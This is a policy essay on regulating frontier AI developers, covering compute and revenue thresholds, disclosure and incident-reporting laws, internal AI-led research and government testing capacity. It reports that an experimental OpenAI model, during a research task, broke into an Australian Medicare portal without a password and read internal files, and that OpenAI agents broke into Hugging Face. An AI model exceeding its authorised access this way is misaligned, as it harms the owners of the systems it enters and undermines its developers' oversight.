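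The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill from July 2026, leaves this gap. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. However, it covers only systems offered to third parties, and it excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have covered that break-in.

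The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this problem by naming internal use separately. A large developer must explain in its safety plan how it decides whether to use a model internally, and must normally send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. The licensed verifiers who assess very large developers must also examine internal use. But these duties apply only in the upper two tiers, so they would not cover Birch.

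The bill also excludes from "deployment" any access that a developer gives an outsider mainly to develop or evaluate the model. This lets a company send an unfinished model to testers without publishing a report first. It could also let a business partner use the model for months by calling the work joint development, so the detailed rules would need to limit what partners may do with it.

### How the line fails

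A company can avoid a threshold by splitting itself up. Suppose Alder moves its researchers and training runs into Alder Research, which directly owns Alder Sales. If Alder Research licenses its models to Alder Sales for a token fee, it has enormous costs and almost no revenue, like Birch.

Most laws prevent this by counting affiliates together. But the FRONTIER Act treats companies as affiliates only if one controls the other through an "intermediary", meaning a third company. Alder Research owns Alder Sales directly, so on a literal reading the two are not affiliates. A court might well reject this reading because it defeats the rule's purpose, but the drafters could remove the doubt by covering both direct and indirect control, as California's law does.

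One sign that a company has split itself up to avoid counting as large is a leading model whose developer is not on the official list of large developers. Another is the transfer of staff, chips or model weights between companies with the same owners. The FRONTIER Act would require large private developers to name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company, which would help officials spot these connections. But a company that had split itself up would no longer count as large and would not have to file, so officials would also need the power to ask companies below the size threshold about their ownership.

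Thresholds can also come to cover too many companies. As computing power gets cheaper, more ordinary firms can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan recall that critics made this objection to SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, and that its drafters added the $100 million cost test in response. An authority can recognise the problem when the number of covered developers grows quickly but the most capable models still come from the same few companies. Its staff then spend their time on reports about models that pose no unusual danger. The FRONTIER Act's money tests would limit the problem by keeping most newcomers in the bottom tier, and the Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years.

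More efficient training methods cause the opposite problem, because they let a developer reach a dangerous level of ability without crossing the threshold. Authorities can detect this only if some models below the threshold are independently tested for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and compared with covered models. The European Commission could individually designate a model that performed as well as covered ones. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to set thresholds that include every developer whose work presents catastrophic risk, but it allows the Under Secretary only to raise them. Congress would therefore have to pass a new law to cover the developer of a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

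## Requiring developers to disclose what they are building

Disclosure is the least a law can require of the companies it covers. A disclosure duty requires a developer to give specified information to the public or to an authority, but leaves decisions about training and release to the developer. California adopted such duties in SB 53 in 2025, and they took effect in January 2026.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the European Union, developers can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, according to *General-Purpose AI Code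 of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki.

| Disclosure | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public; yearly review; changes published within 30 days | Same | To the AI Office; public summary as necessary |
| Report on each model | Public, at or before release | Same | To the AI Office before the model goes on the market; public summary as necessary |
| Incident report | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery | To an office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of a reasonable belief | To the AI Office, and national authorities where applicable, within 2 to 15 days of awareness |
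| Report on internal use | Confidential summary every three months, or on another schedule that the developer sets | Same, but the state office must agree to any other schedule | No separate report |

### Safety frameworks and model reports

A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it manages the most serious risks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it decides whether a model's abilities could cause a catastrophe and what safeguards it then applies. The developer also has to explain how it protects unreleased weights, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its models internally.

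Because the framework is public, anyone can compare a company's promises with its conduct, and the state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks them. But the law sets no minimum level of safety. It also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a promise only to consider suitable measures is much harder to break than a promise to stop training when a model passes a particular hacking test. Companies can also withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, if they publish and explain the change.

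New York's law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), covers the same topics but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle them. That gives the attorney general somewhat better grounds to object to a vague document. The EU Code goes further by requiring signatories to state in advance what level of risk they would accept and to use that standard to decide whether to proceed, according to the unofficial copy that Zacherl (2025) published as *Code of Practice*.

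California requires every frontier developer to publish a report on each model with basic facts such as its intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Customers can use the reports to compare products, and researchers can check them for missing tests. However, a developer may publish the report at the moment of release, which leaves outsiders no time to object beforehand. The EU's AI Office receives its version of the report before the model goes on the market, so its staff can ask questions first.

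There is still little evidence on the quality of these documents. California's legislature found in 2025 that some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the EU Code's safety chapter went far beyond what the industry was then doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a draft of the Code with companies' public documents, measure by measure. Such a comparison can show what companies have committed to in writing, but not whether their engineers follow those commitments.

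Official evidence will take longer. The European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's duties on these models until August 2026, and California's first yearly summary of incidents is not due until 2027.

### Incident reports

An incident report tells an authority that something has already gone wrong, so that it can warn others or investigate. Its usefulness depends first on what counts as an incident. California and New York use the same four categories:

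- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk

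Three of the four categories require serious harm to have happened already. New York's original act also covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, including a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user", according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The final version kept the 72-hour deadline but adopted California's narrower definition, so developers will have to report very few events to New York within that time.

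The EU Code's deadlines depend on the type of harm. After becoming aware of an incident, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach as five days. The law firm Latham & Watkins complains in *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* that the Code leaves the reporting criteria open, which gives developers some freedom to decide that an event does not qualify.

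Companies may also stay silent because they fear that a report will be used against them. The European Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* expresses doubt that this will hold in practice.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

The best-documented example of late disclosure comes from Australia. In June 2026, OpenAI gave an experimental internal model a research question about government spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). When the model failed to get the data from one public agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, and it read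 internal files.

Australia did not know about the breach until OpenAI disclosed it. The portal held aggregate figures, not individual patients' claims, but the government still took the breach seriously. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why official systems had failed to notice it.

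OpenAI found out about the breach only in August, when it reviewed earlier training and testing after the Hugging Face break-in. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails released in the Australian parliament. The company wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September.

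Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. On those dates Australia waited 84 days, 55 of them before OpenAI had documented the breach and 29 afterwards. (The breach happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, so a count on Australian dates alone gives 83.)

The table applies three reporting deadlines to these dates, with the number of days by which the September email would have missed each one.

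| Deadline | If the clock starts at the event, 18 June | If the clock starts at discovery, 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days (California) | 3 July; 69 days late | 27 August; 14 days late |
| 5 days (EU, serious cybersecurity breach) | 23 June; 79 days late | 17 August; 24 days late |
| 72 hours (New York) | 21 June; 81 days late | 15 August; 26 days late |

OpenAI would have missed every deadline in the table, but these rules probably did not require it to tell Australia anything. Nobody died or was injured, so the breach does not clearly fit California's definition, and New York's law was not yet in force. All three rules also require reports to go to the regulator's own offices. California's office may pass a report on to the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments or the owner of a hacked system. A better rule would cover any serious unauthorised access to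 someone else's computers and require the developer to notify the owner as well as the regulator.

If reporting deadlines ran from the event, all of them would have passed weeks before OpenAI knew about the breach. If they run from discovery, the first 55 days don't count, and a developer that monitors its agents poorly gets more time than one that monitors them well. A legislature could deal with this by starting the deadline at discovery and also requiring developers to review their agents' activity within a fixed period. Reports should give the dates of both the incident and its discovery, so that officials can see how long a problem went unnoticed. Of the two, California's form is required to ask only for the date of the incident.

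"Discovery" needs a definition too. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. New York's wording would rule out such a wait, because its deadline runs from when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

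Early reports are more likely to be wrong. OpenAI said in its September email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. Later that month, after OpenAI published its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), A News reported that the company said the model had accessed credentials. Signatories of the EU Code must send updates every four weeks until they resolve an incident, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). California allows developers to correct their first report if they learn more, but does not require them to.

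Australia lost time as well. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for tips from the public, where nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. A reporting duty therefore needs a named recipient who is on call and knows whom to alert, which costs a government very little to arrange.

### Internal use and automated AI research

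Model reports are due only at release, so California and New York also require regular reports on internal use. These contain only a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk the developer has made. An official would learn what the company had concluded about its risks, but not necessarily how much of its research was being done by AI.

Governments could require developers to report how they divide their computing power between serving customers, training new models, running smaller experiments and running the AI agents that do research. If the agents' share rose from 5% to 30% in a year, the authority would know that the company was relying on them far more, even if it had released nothing. Companies already record what their chips are doing, so this figure is easier to check than most. However, an experiment designed and started by an agent could be counted as an ordinary experiment,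 so the company should also report whether a person or an AI system started each large job.

The share of research that AI leads is closer to what an authority wants to know, but much harder to define. By a measure Anthropic has published, its model Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic decided what counted as "leading" and used its own models to rate the work.

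A percentage like this can mislead even when the company reports it honestly. Suppose a company's staff lead 100 projects and AI leads none. Six months later the staff still lead 100, while AI leads 35 small projects that nobody would otherwise have started. If the measure counts every project equally, AI's share has risen from zero to 26%, although people are leading as much research as before. The measure can also understate AI's role if AI leads only one project but that project matters more than all the others together.

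If Anthropic applied the same scale in both months, the steep rise in its figures is a good reason for officials to look more closely. But nobody can compare its 26% with a figure from OpenAI or Google unless all three companies use the same definition. A regulator would have to write that definition, ask for the underlying numbers as well as the percentage, and look at a sample of the projects.

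The time between a model's first internal use and its release measures how far public knowledge lags behind the company's. California's model report already includes the release date, so the legislature could add the date staff first used the model for research. Some models are never released, so the authority would also need regular reports on how long the company's most capable unreleased model had been in use and whether it had helped build a successor. Developers also delay releases for safety reasons, as OpenAI did with Astra, so a long gap does not prove that a company is hiding something.

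Neither state's law lists any of these figures among the disclosures it requires, though a company might disclose them voluntarily. New York could require them without a new law, because its regulator may consider further reporting requirements to support safety and transparency, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### Protected disclosures by employees

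Developers write all these reports themselves, and an employee may be the only person who can tell an authority that one is missing or false. California forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53. The employee can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. If the employee shows that reporting the problem contributed to their dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

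Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous disclosures. They must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a disclosure, and must normally share the disclosures with directors and officers every quarter. This makes it harder for senior managers to claim later that they knew nothing.

The special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices that agents have taken over much of the company's research might not qualify, and might have no violation or specific danger to report. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report that a company has broken the law. But neither the special protection nor its list of who may receive reports would have helped an OpenAI employee who wanted to warn Australia in August.

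According to the National Law Review, New York's original act banned retaliation against employees who reported serious risks to the developer or the attorney general. The final version replaced that text, and none of the new sections deals with employees. New York will therefore require developers to report incidents sooner than California does, but it will offer less specific protection to employees, who are the most likely to know when a developer has failed to report one.

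### Public or confidential

Publishing the disclosures opens them to far more readers than a government office has, including rival engineers, customers and journalists. It also reduces the damage if the office lacks the staff to understand what it receives. But some of the most useful information is also the most valuable to competitors. For instance, how a company divides its computing power could reveal that it is preparing a large training run.

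Security is a more urgent reason for secrecy. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described a weakness in a working government server. If the agency had been required to publish the email immediately, attackers could have used the weakness before anyone repaired it.

California lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from published documents. Developers must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why. They must also keep the full version for five years, but they do not have to send it to the state. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from public records requests in California and New York. The public will instead get a yearly report with combined, anonymous information about incidents. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to leave out a great deal to keep a company anonymous,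 and customers will not learn which product was involved in an incident.

Officials have their own reasons for preferring secrecy. The emails that Information Age examined show Australian government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to. A fixed period of confidentiality would address much of this worry. The authority could publish the company's name and the type of incident within, say, 30 days, and the technical details once the owner had repaired the weakness. It could keep figures on computing power confidential for longer and publish only broad trends.

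### The objection that disclosure changes little

Like CAISI's voluntary tests, a disclosure duty gives an authority no power to act on what it learns. The law firm ZwillGen lists requirements in the vetoed SB 1047 that California left out of SB 53, including safety procedures before training, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. If a quarterly summary described an alarming internal risk, SB 53 would give the Office of Emergency Services no power to stop the work. Disclosure may also do harm if legislators treat it as proof that they have dealt with the problem.

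California's law presents reporting as a way to track frontier AI development and gather evidence, and it accepts that further legislation may be needed. It also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. This is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure, though it assumes that the evidence will arrive before a disaster and that legislators will act on it.

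The Medicare case partly supports the reply. OpenAI's email was late and went to the wrong place, but it let Services Australia find and confirm the weakness. After Albanese made the breach public, OpenAI apologised, tightened its network restrictions and sent its chief strategy officer to speak at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The breach also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

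However, the victim here was a national government that could summon executives and attract press coverage. A small business with the same weakness in its server could have fixed it but would have had little influence over OpenAI. The EU gives its regulator more options. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to respond to a worrying report by demanding more information, seeking access to the model or ordering its recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

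## Tracking who understands the frontier and building public expertise

Governments can require developers to report on their frontier AI models, but officials must be able to understand the reports. Knowledge of frontier AI is very unevenly spread. A developer's staff may work with a new model for weeks before outsiders hear of it. Officials may then learn about it from a briefing and outside researchers from a published document, while a foreign government may have stolen a copy of the model. A government that tracks who knows what, and when they learn it, can see where it is behind and where it needs more staff.

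### A record of three dates

For each important development, such as a model with a new and dangerous ability, an office could record the dates when the developer, an official able to interpret the finding, and the public each learned of it. This would take little more than a spreadsheet, but each date needs a definition.

If the developer's date depended only on a test result, a company could postpone it by delaying the test. The office should therefore use the date of the first test that revealed the ability or of the model's first internal use, whichever came earlier.

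An official should count as understanding only if they have seen the underlying results and can explain how the tests worked and what they could have missed. Attending a briefing should not be enough. The office should also record the official's name, because the government may lose the knowledge when they resign. The public should count as knowing only when outside researchers have enough detail to question the developer's claim.

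Different gaps between the dates need different remedies. If officials understand a finding months after the developer does, the government needs earlier reports or better staff. If officials understand it months before the public does, they should be able to give a reason for the delay, such as a software flaw that engineers are still repairing. If officials and the public always learn of findings on the same day, the government is probably relying on press releases to follow the frontier.

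Legislators could find out some of the missing dates through hearings. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggests calling company staff to testify. Members of Congress could ask them under oath which models they are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have left embarrassing safety results unpublished.

### The record for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, the *System Card* (2026), gives enough dates to fill in part of the record. The important development was the model's ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

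Anthropic saw early in training that the model was likely to be very capable. For the first time, it held a 24-hour review before widespread internal use, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. On 7 April the company published the model's system card but gave the model only to selected organisations for defensive work.

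The other dates come from news reports, some of which rely on unnamed sources. Anthropic briefed senior US officials on the model's full capabilities before the limited release, according to the Miami Herald. It later briefed agency chief information officers on cyberthreats, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the defence of US civilian networks, got full access to the model about a week before 17 June, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

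| Who | What they had | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | Wide internal use of an early version | 24 February |
| Government testers, whom Anthropic does not name | The model, for tests of hacking and other dangers | Before 7 April |
| Senior US officials | A briefing on its full capabilities | Before 7 April |
| The public | The system card, but not the model | 7 April |
| Chief information officers of federal agencies | Briefings on defending their systems | 7 and 8 May |
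| House Homeland Security Committee | A briefing on the model's ability to find software flaws | Mid-May |
| CISA | Full access to the model | About 10 June |

In the three-date record, the developer's date is 24 February and the public's is 7 April, 42 days later. Both dates are approximate because Anthropic does not say when its tests first revealed the hacking ability, and because most outside researchers could read about the model after 7 April but not test it.

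The official's date is the hardest to fill in. Some government testers had the model early enough for Anthropic to use their results in its risk assessment, so they probably understood it before the public did. But Anthropic does not say which government they worked for or when they started. Without those details, outsiders can't tell how long the United States had to prepare.

### Access and interpretation

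CISA's experience shows that an agency can be briefed on a model without being able to use it. Anthropic said in April that it had briefed CISA, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the agency was not among the more than 40 companies and organisations with access to the model. CISA could not run the model on its own systems or check what Anthropic had told it.

When CISA got access in June, it still had no clear guidance from the White House on what to do with it. By early July, about three months after the public announcement, the agency was using the model to search government software for flaws that spies and criminals could exploit, according to three people cited in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). Anthropic, the administration or the dispute between them may have caused the delay, but senior officials with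 a record of who had access would have seen in April that the country's main cyber defence agency did not have it.

An authority can also have plenty of information and misread it. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story published by La Nación, Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to test AI agents, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Testers used to check only whether the agent had booked the right flight. That check misses serious mistakes the agent made along the way, which testers can find only by going through every step. An official who doesn't know this may accept a table of success rates and believe that the agent is safe, instead of asking the developer for the full logs.

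These two problems need different solutions, because more reporting helps an office whose experts lack data but hurts one that already has more reports than its staff can understand.

### The American and British testing centres

The US government's best source of this expertise is the Commerce Department's testing centre, known as CAISI for most of 2026 and now as CAISSI. In April a former Anthropic researcher became its director, and within days the White House asked him to resign, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason.

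His successor, Chris Fall, had worked at the Energy Department and the White House science office, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Fall resigned in July, and Arvind Raman, who heads the centre's parent institute, took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

The White House also restricted what the centre could publish. In May officials made it remove an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. In June they told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration carried out the president's new order on AI. Congress began asking about the halt in August, but the centre had not resumed publishing by November.

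Accounts of what the staff could do in private differ. Dean Ball wrote in *What Should Be Done*, a June essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that they had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the time since Mythos appeared and could not even talk to other agencies. The Hindustan Times reported that the centre was still testing models and coordinating with other agencies. Both accounts could be true if they describe different weeks. If Ball's account is right, some of the officials best able to interpret Mythos could not help the rest of the government prepare for it.

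The centre's $10 million budget limits it too. If each employee costs $300,000 a year, including office space and benefits, the whole budget would pay for about 33 people and leave nothing for computing power, which testers need in large amounts. The UK AI Security Institute has roughly $80 million.

The June 2026 draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would authorise $100 million a year for the US centre from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That would put its funding slightly ahead of its British counterpart's, although Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill. The draft would also establish the centre in law for the first time, which might matter as much as the money because a president can more easily reorganise an office whose job Congress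 has never defined. Wiblin suggests adding the funding to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill, because presidents find those hard to veto.

Britain has also been more consistent. Winter and Bullock note that the governments of Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer, from opposing parties, judged the institute partly by whether it hired researchers from frontier developers. The institute has shared results and run joint tests with the American centre, which gives the United States a second group of experts to learn from. But that group can't replace domestic experts whom American officials can call on in an emergency.

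Solving the hiring problem would take more than money. Winter and Bullock want governments to pay experts more and recruit them faster. They also suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the US government could call in during an emergency. They want the European Union to cut hiring delays and resist political pressure to hire proportionally from every member state.

A government could set up a reserve corps fairly quickly, but many of the corps's members would work for the companies the government needed to assess. An OpenAI engineer would have a conflict of interest when judging a model from OpenAI or one of its rivals. If the government excluded everyone with such a conflict, it might have few frontier experts left. It would therefore need permanent staff who understood the models well enough to challenge the reserve's advice.

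### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal work on AI, which President Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". The group reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* describes the careers of its four leaders.

| Leader | Current post | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, chair | Director of national intelligence | Chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission; US attorney in New York; degrees in engineering and law |
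| Andrew Ferguson, vice chair | Chair of the Federal Trade Commission | Solicitor general of Virginia; counsel in the Senate |
| Emil Michael, vice chair | Pentagon's chief technology officer | Chief business officer of Uber; investment banking; law degree |
| Scott Kupor, vice chair | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Managing partner of a venture capital firm; law degree |

The other members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The article lists David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI czar, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, also names the Treasury secretary.

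The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. This started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, so its report is due around 12 February 2027. The report has to cover the following, according to the Hindustan Times:

- AI risks and cybersecurity
- civil liberties
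- standards for advanced models
- the possible consequences of too much regulation

The charter also reportedly asks the group to consider whether the law should require developers to report security breaches. Michael will build a system for developers to give the government early warnings. The group has asked the president's science advisers for a separate report on cybersecurity, biological risks and "model control and accountability". The members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting.

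Mint's account of the four leaders' careers mentions no work building or testing AI models. That need not be a serious weakness, because senior officials rarely do technical work themselves. But they need staff who can tell them when a developer's claim is weak, and the White House has released few details about the group. Some of that expertise could come from the science advisers and from the testing centre's staff, who now report informally to a White House office.

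Kupor may be the most useful member for building expertise, because his agency oversees federal hiring. If the final report proposes higher pay and faster recruitment for AI specialists, he is well placed to act on it. Clayton has cited the risk-management models of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission as examples to learn from. Both agencies employ permanent specialists, whom a group with a 120-day task cannot replace. Trahan criticised the group for lacking a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

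### Building capacity before writing strict rules

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build this expertise before they impose strict rules. They call the strategy "radical optionality": governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost any amount on being able to regulate well later. Their argument depends on four assumptions:

- AI could bring changes as large as those of the Industrial Revolution within ten years.
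- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to limit their risks.
- A technology that powerful, with military uses, will need some government oversight.
- Building the necessary institutions takes years.

If all four are true, a government that waits for clear evidence of danger before it starts hiring will be too late to respond sensibly. It may do nothing useful, or panic and impose harsh rules it doesn't understand. A government that writes detailed rules now will probably regulate the wrong things, and Winter and Bullock point out that such rules are hard to undo. Expertise is useful in either case, and it costs taxpayers money without slowing developers much.

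They add that the spending would be worthwhile even if it had a 95% chance of being wasted. With a 5% chance of success, $100 million spent on the testing centre would break even if success were worth $2 billion, because 5% of $2 billion is $100 million. That $2 billion is twice the damage at which California's law treats an incident as catastrophic. The 5% is an illustration, not an estimate, but the sums are small enough that the argument would hold at much worse odds.

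The argument is weaker for things that money cannot quickly buy. Few people understand frontier models, and each one a government hires is unavailable to outside evaluators. A larger budget also would not have stopped the White House from removing the US centre's first director of 2026 for political reasons. The White House stopped the centre from publishing too, yet Winter and Bullock rely on oversight by the White House and Congress to keep regulators in check.

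The most serious objection is that the capacity may arrive too late. Wiblin says that growing evidence, including a recent METR report, suggests that AI could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027. The proposed $100 million budget starts with fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. If Winter and Bullock are right that institutions take years to build, an effort that starts then would not be ready. Wiblin's date is uncertain, but a strategy designed for uncertainty should still work if he is right.

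Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may eventually stop being enough, and that dangerous systems may then need real regulation. Recognising that point early enough is difficult, and an office that is still hiring its first engineers may miss it.

Even so, the release restrictions of June 2026 support their warning about rules without expertise. By Ball's account, officials limited access to new models before anyone in the administration knew what a developer would have to do to get approval. He expected them to keep refusing every request until they had a standard. Strict powers did not make up for the missing knowledge and left officials little choice but to refuse.

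A reasonable compromise is to pass some rules now that take effect only when a stated event occurs, such as a model becoming able to carry out a serious cyberattack without help. Winter and Bullock themselves recommend such rules. This would give legislators time to debate the rules and the authority time to hire. The authority would still need a small team able to recognise the event, so that team should come first. The need for a much larger institution is a weaker reason to delay passing the rules.

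Governments can also build capacity by drafting laws in advance. Wiblin expects another shocking AI incident to make politicians far more willing to act, but he expects the typical legislator involved to know much less about AI than today. A draft that experts had already examined would be more likely to hold up under that pressure than one written in the week after the incident.

### Stolen models

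Theft spreads knowledge of the frontier without the consent of the developer or the government. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model, remove its safeguards and test it. Stolen training methods can be even more valuable in the long run because they also help the thief build the next model. If the American lead over China is only months, a single theft could remove most of it.

Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that China is already stealing weights from American companies, which could give it more access to frontier models than the US government has. He offers no evidence of theft, but the comparison is plausible, since a foreign state with a copy of Mythos in April would have had more access than CISA did. Winter and Bullock cite the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, who judged security at frontier developers too poor to stop a determined effort by a country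 like China.

Theft of a model's weights also undermines other controls. If a developer finds that a model is dangerous, it can delay the release while engineers fix the software that the model could attack. The delay achieves much less if a foreign government or criminal group already has the weights.

The knowledge record should therefore include a separate estimate of when a foreign state might have obtained each important model. Intelligence agencies would seldom know the exact date, so they should state how confident they are. They should also keep the entry secret. An unexplained transfer of a very large file from a developer's network would be one reason to revise the estimate.

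Winter and Bullock want the US government to write detailed security standards for developers. These would be voluntary, but the government could require companies to meet them to receive federal contracts, as the Pentagon already does with its cybersecurity rules. The government could also share what it knows about foreign governments' plans, which companies cannot easily find out. The June draft bill would take a smaller step by having the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, examine how well developers protect their weights.

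Building public expertise adds some risk, because each office that holds a copy of a model gives thieves another target. The US government has decades of experience handling classified information, but officials often don't need a copy. They could test the model on the developer's computers and take away only the results.

### Secrecy and concentrated access

Governments have good reasons to keep some frontier work secret, because it could be stolen or misused. But Ball thinks AI is much more likely to turn out badly if only a few actors can use the most advanced models, because those actors will probably be ones that already have great economic and political power, including the federal government. He argues that if they also use the models out of public view, the result is incompatible with a democratic republic.

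Ball also argues for wider access on practical grounds. Developers learn how well their safeguards work partly by watching large numbers of people use a model, and businesses find uses nobody predicted. His employer, OpenAI, would profit from wider access, but he accepts that the security concerns are real and that a cautious first release is sensible.

Anthropic had a strong reason to restrict Mythos, because the model would be useful to attackers. Governments usually have a much weaker reason to keep their assessments of models secret. Testers can report how capable a model is and how they reached that conclusion without describing a flaw that an attacker could use. Publishing the assessment lets outside researchers find mistakes in it and tells people without access to the model what others can do with it.

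The United States moved towards more secrecy on both in 2026. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs discretion and secrecy. He thought this approach overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The testing centre could previously share its findings with other researchers because it was a civilian agency, and analysts doubted that security agencies would do the same.

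Greater public expertise could concentrate power. Winter and Bullock consider the objection that a government with more capacity to regulate will be tempted to use it, perhaps against its political enemies. They reply that a good testing office can protect people without giving officials much new power over them, unlike broader emergency powers, which they chose not to recommend. Their reply is mostly convincing, provided the office publishes its findings. If only the president's staff see the findings, they can use them to favour some companies, and nobody outside will be able to object.

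A government could limit this danger by setting a date when each secret finding becomes public and making officials justify any extension to a congressional committee with its own technical staff. It could also publish how many companies, public agencies and independent researchers have access to each restricted model. If almost all of those with access were large companies, officials would know that smaller organisations were missing out on protection. The June draft bill would let CISA pay the maintainers of widely used open-source software to fix its flaws, which would protect everyone who runs that software, including organisations without access to the model.

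## Checking developers' claims with auditors and tests

Officials can send someone to check whether a developer's report is accurate. A compliance audit shows whether the developer follows its own safety plan. An adequacy assessment evaluates whether the plan is good enough. A capability test measures what the model can do.

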